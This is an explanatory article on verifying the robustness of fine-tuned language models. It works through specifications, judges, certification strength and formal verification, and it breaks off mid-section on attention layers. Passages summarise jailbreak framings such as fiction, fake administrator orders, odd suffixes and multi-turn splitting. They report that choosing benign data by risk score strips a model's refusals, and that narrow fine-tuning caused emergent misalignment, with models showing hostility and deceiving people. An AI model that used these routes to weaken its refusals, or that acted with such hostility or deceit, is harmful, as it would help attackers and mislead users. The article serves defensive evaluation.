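# Verifying the robustness of fine-tuned language models: methods, guarantees and limits in production

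## What does it mean to verify that a fine-tuned model is robust?

Fine-tuning a language model means training a general text model, called the base model, further on a smaller dataset, for a task such as customer support or a behaviour such as refusing dangerous requests. The resulting model is robust if its behaviour stays acceptable when its inputs vary, whether innocently, as with a typing error, or because someone is trying to break it. In *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) draw roughly this distinction between adversarial robustness, which concerns manipulated prompts, and out-of-distribution robustness, which concerns inputs unlike the training data. Verifying robustness means stating an exact claim and trying to establish it for every input it covers, including those nobody has typed yet, so a good record in use is not enough.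 Most of the theory was developed for much smaller networks, often image classifiers, and with language models much of the difficulty is in stating an exact claim at all.

The example throughout is an invented bank that downloads an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter) with 8 billion parameters and fine-tunes it for customer support. A guard classifier, which is a separate model, screens incoming messages for toxicity before they reach the fine-tuned model. The system serves a million requests a day. The fine-tuned model's size is within the range covered by current research. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh et al., 2025) tested its verifier on five open-weight models with between 4 and 70 billion parameters.

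### From a prompt to an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary $V$. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, write the model as a function that takes a sequence of tokens and returns a probability for every token that could come next. To produce text, a program computes these probabilities, draws one token at random according to them, appends it to the sequence and starts again. It stops at a special end-of-text token or at a length limit $L$. The probability of a whole answer $y = (y_1, \dots, y_L)$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product of the single steps:

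$$\Pr(y \mid x) = \prod_{\ell=1}^{L} \Pr(y_\ell \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{\ell-1})$$

The model's answer to a prompt is a random draw, so two runs can differ. There are about $|V|^L$ possible answers, far too many to list, and nearly all of them have a probability above zero, however small. Nazeri and colleagues similarly point out that training can make harmful answers extremely improbable, but rarely impossible.

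The operator's settings also matter, most of all temperature, which sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. In one example, Nazeri and colleagues sampled answers from the same model to the same prompt and saw no harmful answers at temperature 0.7 and four at 1.0. A claim about the bank's model is therefore incomplete unless it states the temperature. If the program always takes the most probable token instead of drawing one, the answer becomes a fixed function of the prompt, which is what most of the older verification theory assumes.

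### What fine-tuning changes

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) write the updated weights as $\Phi_0 + \Delta\Phi$, where $\Phi_0$ is the original weights and the change $\Delta\Phi$ contains as many numbers as the model. For the bank's model, that is 8 billion numbers.

Their alternative, the LoRA adapter, leaves the original weights alone. For a weight matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, training adjusts only two thin matrices, $B$ ($d \times r$) and $A$ ($r \times k$), with the rank $r$ much smaller than $d$ or $k$. The model then computes with

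$$W = W_0 + BA$$

$B$ starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect until training begins. Hu and colleagues cut the stored size of a fine-tuned GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. For Llama-3.1-8B, which is the size of the bank's model, Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* gives about 3 million adapter parameters at rank 1 and 700 million at rank 256 across all layers. In production, the operator can add $BA$ to $W_0$ permanently, or keep the adapter separate and swap it for another as needed.

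Adding a small adapter to a verified base model does not necessarily leave it nearly verified. The product $BA$ takes little room to store, but it is a full $d \times k$ matrix and can alter every entry of $W_0$. An adapter also may not change the model in the same way as full fine-tuning. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods produce weight matrices with very different structures.

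In reinforcement-learning fine-tuning, the model writes answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable. Each score carries little information. Thinking Machines estimates that a run with 10,000 mathematics problems and 32 attempts at each supplies about 320,000 bits, roughly a tenth of the number of parameters in a rank-1 adapter. Reinforcement learning may also change fewer weights. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that over 70% of the weights kept their initial values, whereas supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers, changed most of them. But this difference seems to come from the training data. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that supervised training also changed relatively few weights when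 the examples resembled what the model already produced, and that a preference-based method trained on unfamiliar data left only 6.8% of the weights unchanged.

None of these counts establishes how a model will behave. A proof applies to one function with one set of weights. Fine-tuning gives the bank a different function, which may, for example, refuse fewer requests than the base model did.

### Stating the claim

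*A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) borrows its scheme from the verification of hardware and software: the model is the system, the attacker is the environment, and robustness is the specification. A specification, the exact claim to be checked, has two halves. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) defines them as a condition on the input and a condition on the output. The verifier's task is to decide whether every input that meets the first leads to an output that meets the second, and if not, to return a counterexample. For robustness around a given input $x$ the claim reads

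$$\forall x' \in S(x): \; P(f(x'))$$

Here $f$ is the model, $P$ is the property its output must have, and $S(x)$ is the perturbation set, which contains all the altered versions of $x$ that the claim covers.

For images, $S(x)$ is easy to define. It is usually the set of all images in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a small amount $\epsilon$, as in *SoundnessBench* (2024). *FAME* (2026) uses the example of a handwritten 7, where the property holds if the network scores "7" higher than every other digit for every image in the set. In *SoK*, Li, Xie and Li (2020) recast this as minimising, over $S(x)$, the margin between the correct label's score and another label's score. The property holds if that minimum is above zero for every other label.

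Text has no such obvious neighbourhood. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, describes three ways to measure how much a prompt has changed. One counts replaced tokens, and another also counts insertions and deletions. The third compares embeddings, numerical summaries of meaning, so its result depends on the embedding model used. These measures can give very different results. Deleting "not" from "do not block my card" reverses the meaning with a single edit, while a thorough paraphrase changes almost every token but keeps the meaning. The value of a robustness proof therefore depends on which measure the specification uses.

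Researchers have mainly studied two properties. The simpler one is that a classifier keeps its label when words are replaced. For the bank's guard, $S(x)$ might contain every version of a message made by keeping each word or replacing it with a synonym from a fixed list, and $P$ is that the label doesn't change. The set is finite but large, so a 20-word message with four alternatives for each word has $5^{20}$ versions, about 95 trillion. Whether $P$ holds for any one version is beyond dispute, because checking it only requires comparing two labels. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) counts word-list perturbations among the "toy specifications" of earlier work, too narrow for systems that talk to the public. That criticism seems fair for chat models but less fair for a guard, which outputs only a label and faces attackers who do swap words.

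The other property is that a chat model keeps refusing harmful requests under adversarial prompts. Here $S(x)$ should contain every way of presenting the request: as fiction, as an order from a supposed administrator, with a string of odd characters at the end, or in parts over a long conversation. Maloyan points out that injected instructions need not be small changes by any formal distance. The set has no agreed boundary, so a result can hold only for the part that someone has defined. The output condition is no easier to define, because no formula captures "gives no real help with a crime".

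A judge replaces the formula. The judge is the program, model or person that decides whether an output violates the specification. Nazeri and colleagues allow judges ranging from a list of banned words to a trained classifier to human moderators. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees hold relative to the chosen judge, which is true of every verifier. Judges make many mistakes. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared automated judges with human majority votes on 596 answers. A purpose-built classifier caught 97% of the harmful answers, but about one in six of the answers it flagged was harmless. Three chat models used as judges caught between 6% and 65%. The measured attack success rate, the share of adversarial attempts that obtain the forbidden behaviour, can therefore vary widely between judges for the same answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports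 a human audit of adversarial evaluations in which leading language-model judges did no better than chance on average. A valid proof that relies on such a judge may therefore cover the wrong set of answers.

There remains the problem that the answers are random. If almost every string of tokens has some probability, then "the model never gives a harmful answer" is false for almost any model that samples, and a useful claim has to be about rates. In the probabilistic form, inputs come from a distribution $D$ and violations must be rarer than a threshold $\varepsilon$:

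$$\Pr_{x' \sim D,\; y \sim f(x')}\big[\,y \text{ violates } P\,\big] \le \varepsilon$$

Chaudhary and colleagues give the example of a claim that a model responds safely with probability at least 0.99 over a distribution of prompts meant to elicit harm.

This formula averages over two random draws, the prompt and the answer, so it can hide how violations are spread across prompts. A model with a 1% violation rate may fail 1% of the time on every prompt, or every time on 1% of prompts. In the second case, an attacker who finds one of those prompts can cause a violation whenever they use it. Wadhwa and colleagues treat the two draws separately. They first bound the probability of an acceptable answer to a single prompt over the model's whole output distribution, and call the prompt risky if that probability is below a threshold. They then sample prompts to estimate what share of them is risky.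 One can also require the probability of a violation to stay below $\varepsilon$ for every $x'$ in $S(x)$, which is about the strongest claim that makes sense for a chat model that samples its answers.

### Four strengths of evidence

A verification method is sound if it never declares a false claim proved, and complete if, given enough time, it proves or disproves every claim. Soundness alone doesn't make a method useful, since a program that answers "not verified" to everything is sound. Practical verifiers usually give up completeness, which *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes as the absence of false alarms. According to Li and colleagues, complete verification is NP-complete even for simple networks, so computing time can grow very quickly with network size. Most methods for larger networks therefore compute a conservative bound on the margin instead. When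 such a method fails to verify an input, the user can't tell whether the model is not robust there or the bound is too loose.

When a sound method succeeds, it produces a certificate, which is a proof that the specification holds, either with certainty or with a stated probability of error. However, the software that implements the method may have bugs, even if the method is sound in theory. *SoundnessBench* points out that when one verifier reports success and no other can refute it, there is no ready way to test the result.

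The evidence that a developer can offer for a robustness claim comes in four strengths, here from the strongest down:

1. *Certain proof.* The property holds for every $x'$ in $S(x)$.
2. *Proof with a stated error probability.* The claim still covers every $x'$ in $S(x)$, but the procedure uses random draws and may certify a false claim with probability at most $\alpha$. Li and colleagues require that, whenever a counterexample exists, the procedure answer "not verified" with probability at least $1-\alpha$, for example 99.9%.
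3. *Statistical estimate.* From independent draws one infers, with a stated confidence, that violations under the distribution $D$ are rarer than $\varepsilon$.
4. *Failure to find a counterexample.* The property held for every input in a finite set $T$ that somebody tried.

Proofs with an error probability are easy to confuse with statistical estimates, because both come with a small error probability. Bad luck could make a proof's certificate false, whereas an estimate's bound can be true even though counterexamples exist, since a failure rate of one in a million is not zero. Moreover, an attacker doesn't draw prompts from $D$. Chaudhary and colleagues accept these limits. They regard isolated failures as inevitable in so large a space of inputs, and statistical certification as the strongest guarantee attainable for systems in real use.

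The gap between a failed search and a proof is a matter of quantifiers. The negation of the robustness claim is

$$\exists x' \in S(x): \; \neg P(f(x'))$$

and a single such input refutes the claim for good. An attack is a search for that input. If the search fails, the tester has learned that $P$ holds for all $x'$ in $T$, and $T$ is only a part of $S(x)$. A statement about all of $S(x)$ implies the one about $T$. The reverse holds only if $T$ happens to be the whole set. Take the 20-word message again: a million attempts cover about one version in 95 million. With sampled answers the position is worse, because one acceptable answer to a prompt doesn't show that the next will be acceptable too.

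The count does understate the value of a good attack, which targets weak spots instead of trying versions at random. According to Li and colleagues, attacks overestimate robustness, verification underestimates it, and the true value lies in between. An attack guaranteed to find a counterexample whenever one exists would be a complete verifier. But if an attack finds none, the tester can't tell from that result alone whether the model was robust or the attack was weak.

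### What the bank would like to claim

The bank's most modest claim is that, for every message in a chosen set, replacing words from a fixed list never changes the guard's label. A proof is easiest to imagine for this claim because the input set is finite and the property is exact.

The support model's managers would most like to claim that it refuses every harmful request, however a customer phrases it. They can't yet state this precisely, because they would first have to specify which phrasings count and then find a judge they trust. Whatever claim they settle on has to be about the fine-tuned model as it runs, with its adapter and temperature setting, so a certificate for the base model would not establish it.

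Another claim concerns ordinary traffic, for instance that fewer than one answer in a million breaks the bank's rules. At a million requests a day, that permits about one bad answer daily. A threshold of one in a hundred, as in the example from Chaudhary and colleagues, would permit 10,000.

The bank needs a further step before it can conclude from these that the system as a whole is safe. A harmful request must get past the guard and then the model's own refusals, but the guard's label can be stable and wrong. For example, a polite request for help emptying somebody else's account contains nothing toxic, so a guard with a perfect robustness certificate would pass it and all its rewordings to the model.

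## How does fine-tuning change the robustness of a model that was already tested?

Evidence that harmless training data can weaken a model's refusals dates back to 2023. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) studied Llama-2-7b-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo, two chat models that refused nearly all harmful requests. They trained each for one pass on Alpaca or Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions with answers. They gave the models 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 rate the answers from 1 to 5. After training on Alpaca, the share of answers with the worst rating rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The increases were somewhat smaller with Dolly.

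The damage varied by topic. Fraud, economic harm, malware and political campaigning were consistently among the more vulnerable categories, and a bank that looked only at the average across categories could miss the damage in the first two. Larger learning rates, which change the weights more at each training step, generally increased the damage. Both models are old, and later studies disagree about how general the effect is.

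### The same recipe, different scores

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, asked how repeatable such measurements are. They fine-tuned two small open-weight models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, with LoRA adapters on Dolly and on an equally large subset of Alpaca (14,624 examples each). Each run went through its data five times, and they saved a copy of the model (a checkpoint) after each pass. They repeated each run with five random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in training. Including further runs on answers the Llama model wrote itself, this produced 150 checkpoints.

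The test was SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests in 44 categories. A fine-tuned Mistral model judged whether each answer gave substantial help with the request. The harmfulness score is the share of requests that received such help.

Fine-tuning on Dolly or Alpaca raised this score in every case, but by varying amounts. After four passes through Dolly with the same settings, the Llama model scored 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another, a difference of about 40 harmful answers. This was the largest gap, and random sampling of the answers probably contributed to it. Scores also varied when Fraser and colleagues tested a single checkpoint five times at temperature 0.7, generally more for fine-tuned models than for base models.

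The absolute scores need careful interpretation. The judge can count a harmless answer as compliance, as it did when one model was asked for insults to use at a family dinner and produced a bland remark about the economy. Fraser and colleagues describe both base models as instruction-tuned, but the versions they link to lack the "Instruct" label that such releases usually carry. The models may therefore have refused fewer requests before fine-tuning than a finished chat model would.

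Their most informative experiment kept the questions and training procedure but replaced the human-written answers with the Llama model's own. The resulting models were far less harmful than those trained on the human answers. One pass through the self-answered Dolly questions made the model slightly safer than before, although further passes reversed this. The damage therefore seems to come mainly from the unfamiliar content or format of the answers, and much less from the mechanics of training an adapter.

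Testing once before tuning and once after can show the bank that a particular checkpoint got worse. If the bank deploys that checkpoint, variation between training seeds doesn't matter, though it should still repeat the test to average out sampling noise. If it retrains every month with the same recipe, last month's score doesn't apply to the new checkpoint. To find out whether a new recipe is safer than the old one, the bank needs more than one training run of each, because a gap of several points between single runs could be due to the seeds.

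### One hundred harmless examples

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as released and after extra safety training on either 256 or about 10,000 examples of refusals. Both versions with extra training had an attack success rate of 0% on HEx-PHI, a benchmark of harmful requests, with GPT-4o mini as the judge.

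They then fine-tuned all the weights on 100 random Alpaca examples, which takes only 25 training steps at their settings. Attack success rose to 85.7% on the Llama version with 256 safety examples and 59.6% on the one with 10,000. The Qwen versions reached 72.4% and 67.5%, and training on Dolly gave similar figures. The released Llama model went from 6.2% to 75.4%, so it ended up safer than the version with 256 safety examples, which had looked safer before fine-tuning. A perfect score on the base model is evidently a poor predictor of how well its refusals will survive fine-tuning.

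The training method mattered a great deal. The table shows results for the released Llama model, averaged over two seeds. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and ASAM is a training method for finding weights that can be changed slightly with little harm.

| Training on Alpaca | Attack success, 100 examples | Attack success, 5,000 examples | MMLU, 100 examples | MMLU, 5,000 examples |
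|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 75.4% | 71.2% | 55.0% | 28.0% |
| All weights, with ASAM | 63.3% | 68.5% | 59.6% | 35.9% |
| LoRA adapter, rank 32 | 2.4% | 44.8% | 68.2% | 65.3% |

Before fine-tuning, attack success was 6.2% and the MMLU score was 68.6%. Full fine-tuning on 5,000 examples brought the MMLU score close to the 25% expected from guessing, and nobody would deploy such a model. Even 100 examples lowered it by nearly 14 points, which suggests the training was harsh. However, the Qwen model lost under 5 points and its attack success still reached 63.6%, so a model can stop refusing most attacks while keeping most of its general knowledge.

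The collapse looks less extreme on a second benchmark, StrongREJECT. The version with 10,000 safety examples resisted 90% of attacks before fine-tuning and 47% after it, but the released model, without the extra safety training, resisted only 45% before fine-tuning. On this benchmark, fine-tuning on the 100 examples roughly undid the extra safety training.

### Does it matter which examples?

An older explanation is that the damage comes from a few outliers, harmless examples that happen to push the weights in much the same direction as harmful ones. If so, leaving them out should prevent it. Guo and colleagues tested this by using two ranking methods from earlier work to select the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least with safety. Selection helped somewhat but did not protect the model. With one method, attack success on the three Llama versions still reached 53% to 55%, compared with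 63% to 83% for random examples. With the other, it was 62% to 71%, and for one version the selected examples did more damage than random ones.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, found that selection matters far more. They first trained one copy of the model to be safer and another to be harmful, and recorded the direction in which each had moved. For every training example $z$, they then computed

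$$\text{risk}(z) = \sum_m \big\langle u_m(z),\; d_m - s_m \big\rangle$$

Here $u_m(z)$ is the direction in which the example pushes weight matrix $m$, and $d_m$ and $s_m$ are the harmful and safe directions for that matrix, all scaled to length one. A high score means the example moves the model towards the harmful copy. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA on the 1,000 riskiest Dolly examples gave an attack success rate of 79.8%, compared with 4.7% for the 1,000 least risky. Something similar seems to hold for models that take speech as input. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on selected harmless recordings raised attack success from single digits to as much as 87.12%.

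*Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) reported that fine-tuning on ordinary harmless data barely changed a model's harmfulness. After an adapter for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on 100 examples from a cleaned version of Alpaca, the mean harmfulness rating, on a scale from 1 to 5, went from 1.01 to 1.00. Harmfulness increased when the training examples paired helpful answers with harmless requests that the model had tended to refuse. Across four matched datasets with identical answers, the rating after training rose from 1.07 to 2.03 as the share of requests the model had originally refused rose from 6% to 88%. Llama Guard, a standard content filter, flagged none of the examples in the paper's main dataset.

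This last finding may be the most relevant to a bank. Customers ask how card cloning works or how to spot a forged cheque, and a cautious model will sometimes refuse to answer. Fine-tuning it to answer such questions is reasonable, but this trains the model to replace refusals with answers, which may carry over to requests it should refuse. The bank could at least run the base model on the training questions before fine-tuning and count how many it refuses.

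Much of the disagreement between these studies may be due to how intensively they trained the models. Guo and colleagues changed all the weights at a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of a Qwen model at a tenth of that rate, attack success was only 10.7% even with the riskiest examples. The 100-example LoRA run in the table also did no damage. But the studies used different models, benchmarks and judges, and none varied the learning rate, the method and the choice of examples together, so this is only a plausible explanation.

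### Why refusals weaken

One explanation, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues list among those in earlier research, is that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer. Each token depends on the earlier ones, so an answer that opens with an apology will probably continue as a refusal, and one that opens with "Sure" will probably go on to help. A small shift in the probabilities of the opening words could then change the whole answer. Guo and colleagues tested something close to this by making their fine-tuned Llama models begin every answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry". Without any change to the weights, attack success fell from 59.6% to 2.1% for the version with 10,000 safety examples. For the version with 256, it fell from 85.7% to 34.9%, so the opening words can't be the only factor.

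A related idea is that refusals depend on a small part of the model. For a small weight change $\Delta\theta$, one can approximate how far the model's behaviour on harmful requests moves away from its original refusals:

$$\text{change} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, \Delta\theta^{\top} F\, \Delta\theta$$

The Fisher information matrix $F$ measures how sensitive the refusals are to each direction of change. Guo and colleagues estimated it block by block and examined the 64 most sensitive directions in each block. In the original model, the most sensitive direction accounted for 49% of the total for refusals and 27% for science questions. After fine-tuning on 100 examples, the peak sensitivity in one of the last layer's matrices grew 11.2-fold for refusals but only 1.2-fold for science questions. This fits the observation that models lose their refusals before they lose knowledge.

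One group of researchers argues that the fine-tuned model still recognises a harmful request and that fine-tuning disrupts only the last step, from recognition to refusal. They copied the safe model's final-layer activations into the fine-tuned model and recovered 96.9% of its preference for refusing over complying. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the model does almost no computation between the final layer and the choice of the next token, so the copied activations nearly determine the result. Better evidence is that the internal signal for refusing still rose through the middle layers of the fine-tuned model, where a stronger signal for complying overtook it.

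Others put the cause in a gradual drift of the whole model. On this view, the new task and the old refusals share internal representations, and learning one overwrites part of the other. The experiment with self-written answers by Fraser and colleagues fits this, since familiar answers require little new learning. Wang, Zhang and colleagues looked for drift in the weights. At each training step $t$ they measured how far the model had moved along the harmful direction:

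$$p(t) = \langle \theta_t - \theta_0,\; \hat{V}_{\text{danger}} \rangle$$

This number rose steadily during harmless fine-tuning of all three models tested, while movement along the safe direction stayed near zero. Qwen3-8B's safety rating fell only from about 5 to 4 during most of the drift, then dropped below 1 with little further drift. If that pattern is common, a model could pass its safety test after one round of fine-tuning and fail after a second, similar round.

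It is less clear that the drift causes the damage. A copy trained on harmful answers also learns ordinary things, such as how to format an answer, and harmless training may move the weights in the same direction simply because it teaches those things too. Wang, Hu and colleagues compared early weight changes in one type of attention matrix, using cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. Similarity to the changes from one harmful dataset was 0.29 for ordinary harmless data and 0.30 for the data that did weaken refusals. This measure therefore hardly separated the damaging data from the harmless data, although the difference was clearer in a selected 5% of the weights.

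The accounts conflict most directly on whether fine-tuning erases what the model has learned. If it overwrites what the model knows about harmful requests, restoring refusals should take a lot of retraining. Guo and colleagues needed only 10 safety examples to bring attack success back to 0% after the 100-example runs, which counts against overwriting in those runs. With full fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, however, the model's MMLU score collapsed, which shows that it was also forgetting a great deal. Both accounts could be right, but for different amounts of fine-tuning.

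### Broad misbehaviour after narrow training

Fine-tuning can also make a model misbehave on questions that have nothing to do with its training data. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (Gulati and Raval, 2026) describes the original finding by Betley and colleagues that models trained only to write insecure code went on to express hostility to humans, give malicious advice and deceive people. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Unlike weakened refusals, it appears in response to ordinary questions, so a benchmark that contains only harmful requests could miss it.

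Gulati and Raval reproduced the effect with Gemma3-4B, which accepts images and text. They trained adapters on 1,500 examples that paired photographs of faces with racist commentary, then asked unrelated questions about everyday pictures. A judge scored each answer for misalignment from 0 to 100, and they kept the worst of three attempts. The average score rose from 1.4 for the original model to 70.7 with a rank-128 adapter, but only to 41.2 on text-only questions. With a rank-8 adapter, the text-only score was 1.2, so a test without images would have detected almost no misalignment.

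They also report that about ten directions captured 60% to 70% of the variation in the misbehaving model's activations. This resembles the finding that refusals depend on only a few directions. However, they analysed the fine-tuned model's activations instead of the difference from the original, so some of the concentration may not come from fine-tuning. The training data were openly harmful, unlike Alpaca or Dolly. For the bank, the risk comes from old support transcripts in which staff were rude or gave bad advice.

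### Typing errors, synonyms and paraphrases

There is much less research on whether fine-tuned models cope with harmless changes to a prompt. In *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models with LoRA to summarise texts, then altered the texts in three ways: typing errors with some deleted words, synonyms, and full paraphrases. They compared their own new method of training for stability with two older ones. Their main results include neither the untuned models nor plain LoRA, so we can't tell from them whether fine-tuning itself made the models more or less stable.

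Paraphrasing the input affected the summaries more than replacing words with synonyms. For Mistral-7B on biomedical articles, synonyms lowered the quality score, which measures overlap with a reference summary, by under 6% with all three methods. Paraphrases lowered it by 24% and 22% with the older methods and by 9% with the new one. The meaning of the summaries changed much more than these drops indicate. On a measure where 0 means the summary of the altered text has the same meaning as the original summary, synonyms gave 0.21 to 0.27 and paraphrases 0.73 to 0.84. The new method was at the upper end of both ranges despite its better quality score. A model can therefore keep its average score while giving two customers different answers to the same question.

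The mathematics of LoRA gives one reason why an adapter might add to this instability. If a change in the prompt shifts an internal input $h$ by a small amount $\delta$, the output of an adapted matrix becomes

$$(W_0 + BA)(h + \delta) = (W_0 + BA)h + W_0\delta + BA\delta$$

The term $BA\delta$ is new, and it can grow with the adapter. The new method therefore penalises large values of $A$ and $B$, as well as differences in meaning between matching parts of the two outputs. On the Mistral model, a measure of adapter size was 58 with this method and 462 with the better of the older methods, but the combined robustness score was the same.

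### When fine-tuning helps, and what repairs cost

Fine-tuning sometimes makes a model safer. The extra safety training by Guo and colleagues reduced the attack success rate to 0%, and fine-tuning with LoRA on 100 Alpaca examples lowered it slightly for both released models. Fraser and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini became less harmful after fine-tuning on Dolly or Alpaca through OpenAI's service, probably because OpenAI adds its own safeguards.

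The simplest precaution is to mix refusals into the training data. Qi and colleagues tested this when fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on the Alpaca dataset. Without safety examples, fine-tuning raised the rate of worst-rated answers from 5.5% to 31.8%. Adding 250 safety examples lowered the rate to 21.8%, 500 lowered it to 19.7%, and 1,000 lowered it to 22.1%. Most of the increase therefore remained, and using more than 250 examples made little difference.

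LoRA reduces general ability only slightly, as the table shows, but its protection weakened as the training data grew. Risk scoring can guide the choice of data. The scores that Wang, Zhang and colleagues computed on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model also ranked examples correctly for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions. Producing the scores requires training a harmful copy of the model and computing a gradient for every example.

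Repairing a model after fine-tuning seems to take little data. Guo and colleagues needed 50 safety examples to restore refusals after fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless ones. In the LoRA-tuned models, no score on three tests of general ability fell by as much as one point after this repair. But in the fully fine-tuned models that had earlier been trained on 10,000 safety examples, accuracy on yes/no reading questions fell by 11 points for Llama and 13 for Qwen. For emergent misalignment, Gulati and Raval found that further training on harmless examples worked better than adjusting the model's activations as it ran, though neither removed the problem completely.

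Guo and colleagues did not report how often the repaired models refused harmless requests, and such refusals are probably the first drawback a bank would notice. A model that refused every request would also score 0% for attack success. Because the repair is another round of fine-tuning, the bank would have to repeat its tests on the repaired model and include ordinary customer questions.

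## Can a whole language model be proved robust?

A model like the bank's cannot currently be proved robust. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) describe transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, as largely out of reach of practical verifiers. Researchers can prove robustness only for small text classifiers. In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) certified some with up to six layers, and only against changes to a single word. Computing time is part of the difficulty, but the larger part seems to be that the provable bounds become too loose to be useful as networks get deeper.

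### Exact verification

The standard exact, or complete, verifiers work on networks whose only nonlinear unit is the ReLU, which outputs $\max(0, z)$ for an input $z$. The unit is off when $z$ is negative and outputs 0. It is on when $z$ is positive and outputs $z$. If we fix each unit as on or off, the network becomes a linear function, and a computer can quickly find the lowest margin between the right label's score and another's.

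Verification takes so much computation because of the number of combinations to check. A unit whose input keeps the same sign throughout the perturbation set adds no combinations, but every other unit doubles the number. With 300 units whose input can change sign, there are $2^{300}$ combinations, or about $10^{90}$, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Mixed-integer programming expresses the two states as a variable $a$ that must be 0 or 1. If $z$ lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, then $y = \max(0, z)$ is equivalent to

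$$y \ge 0, \quad y \ge z, \quad y \le u\,a, \quad y \le z - l(1-a)$$

With $a = 1$ the inequalities force $y = z$, and with $a = 0$ they force $y = 0$. The solver looks for values that satisfy them for every unit and make the margin zero or negative. Constraint solvers do much the same by logical search, assuming a state for one unit, working out what follows for the others, and backtracking when they reach a contradiction.

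Both methods can discard large groups of combinations at once, so they often finish far sooner than they would by checking every combination. However, because the problem is NP-complete, no known method avoids exponential growth in running time on the hardest cases.

Transformers fit this scheme badly because their attention layers multiply uncertain quantities and use softmax, a smooth function that can't be divided into a finite number of linear pieces. Liu and colleagues mention an exact method for transformers that replace softmax with sparsemax, which is piecewise linear. The solver must also handle quadratic constraints because the multiplications remain, and Liu and colleagues consider the method less scalable than approximate ones.

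### Linear relaxation, step by step

The alternative is to give up completeness and compute a lower bound on the margin. Linear relaxation does this by replacing each curved function with straight upper and lower bounds. Shi, Zhang and colleagues adapted this method to transformers in *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020) and, to their knowledge, were the first to verify one.

A toy network shows how it works. It has one input $x$ between −1 and 1, two ReLU units and the margin

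$$m(x) = 1.5 - \text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(-x)$$

The lowest true margin is 0.5, at $x = 1$ and $x = -1$, so the label never changes. The verifier reaches this result in four steps:

1. *Bound the input.* Since $x$ lies between −1 and 1, so does the input to each unit.
2. *Replace the curves with lines.* Between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, $\text{ReLU}(z)$ lies below the line $u(z-l)/(u-l)$ and above the line $\alpha z$ for any slope $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. Here, $\text{ReLU}(x) \le (x+1)/2$ and $\text{ReLU}(-x) \le (1-x)/2$.
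3. *Carry the lines through the next layer.* Substituting them gives $m(x) \ge 1.5 - (x+1)/2 - (1-x)/2 = 0.5$.
4. *Check the sign.* The bound is positive, which proves the claim.

A cruder method, interval propagation, stores only the highest and lowest value of each unit. Each ReLU can reach 1, so the method gives $m(x) \ge 1.5 - 1 - 1 = -0.5$ and fails to prove a true claim. The two units can't both reach 1 for the same $x$. The linear bounds keep this information because they are still functions of $x$.

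For text, $x$ is an embedding, the list of numbers that represents a word inside the model. The perturbation set contains every list within a distance $\epsilon$ of the original $x_0$ (whether those lists correspond to words of similar meaning is a separate question). If the substitutions end in the lower bound $a^\top x + b$, its lowest value over the whole set is

$$a^\top x_0 + b - \epsilon \lVert a \rVert_q$$

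where $\lVert a \rVert_q$ measures the size of $a$ in a way that matches the chosen distance. The label can't change if this number is positive for every rival label. By repeating the test with different values of $\epsilon$, the verifier finds the largest distance it can certify, the certified radius.

### Why attention is harder

In an attention layer, each position in the text has a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$, all lists of numbers computed from the position's current state. For positions $i$ and $j$, the score, the attention weight and the output are

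$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_l e^{s_{il}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$$

where $d$ is the length of the lists $q$ and $k$. The formula for $a_{ij}$ is the softmax. It turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, so the output is a weighted average of the values.

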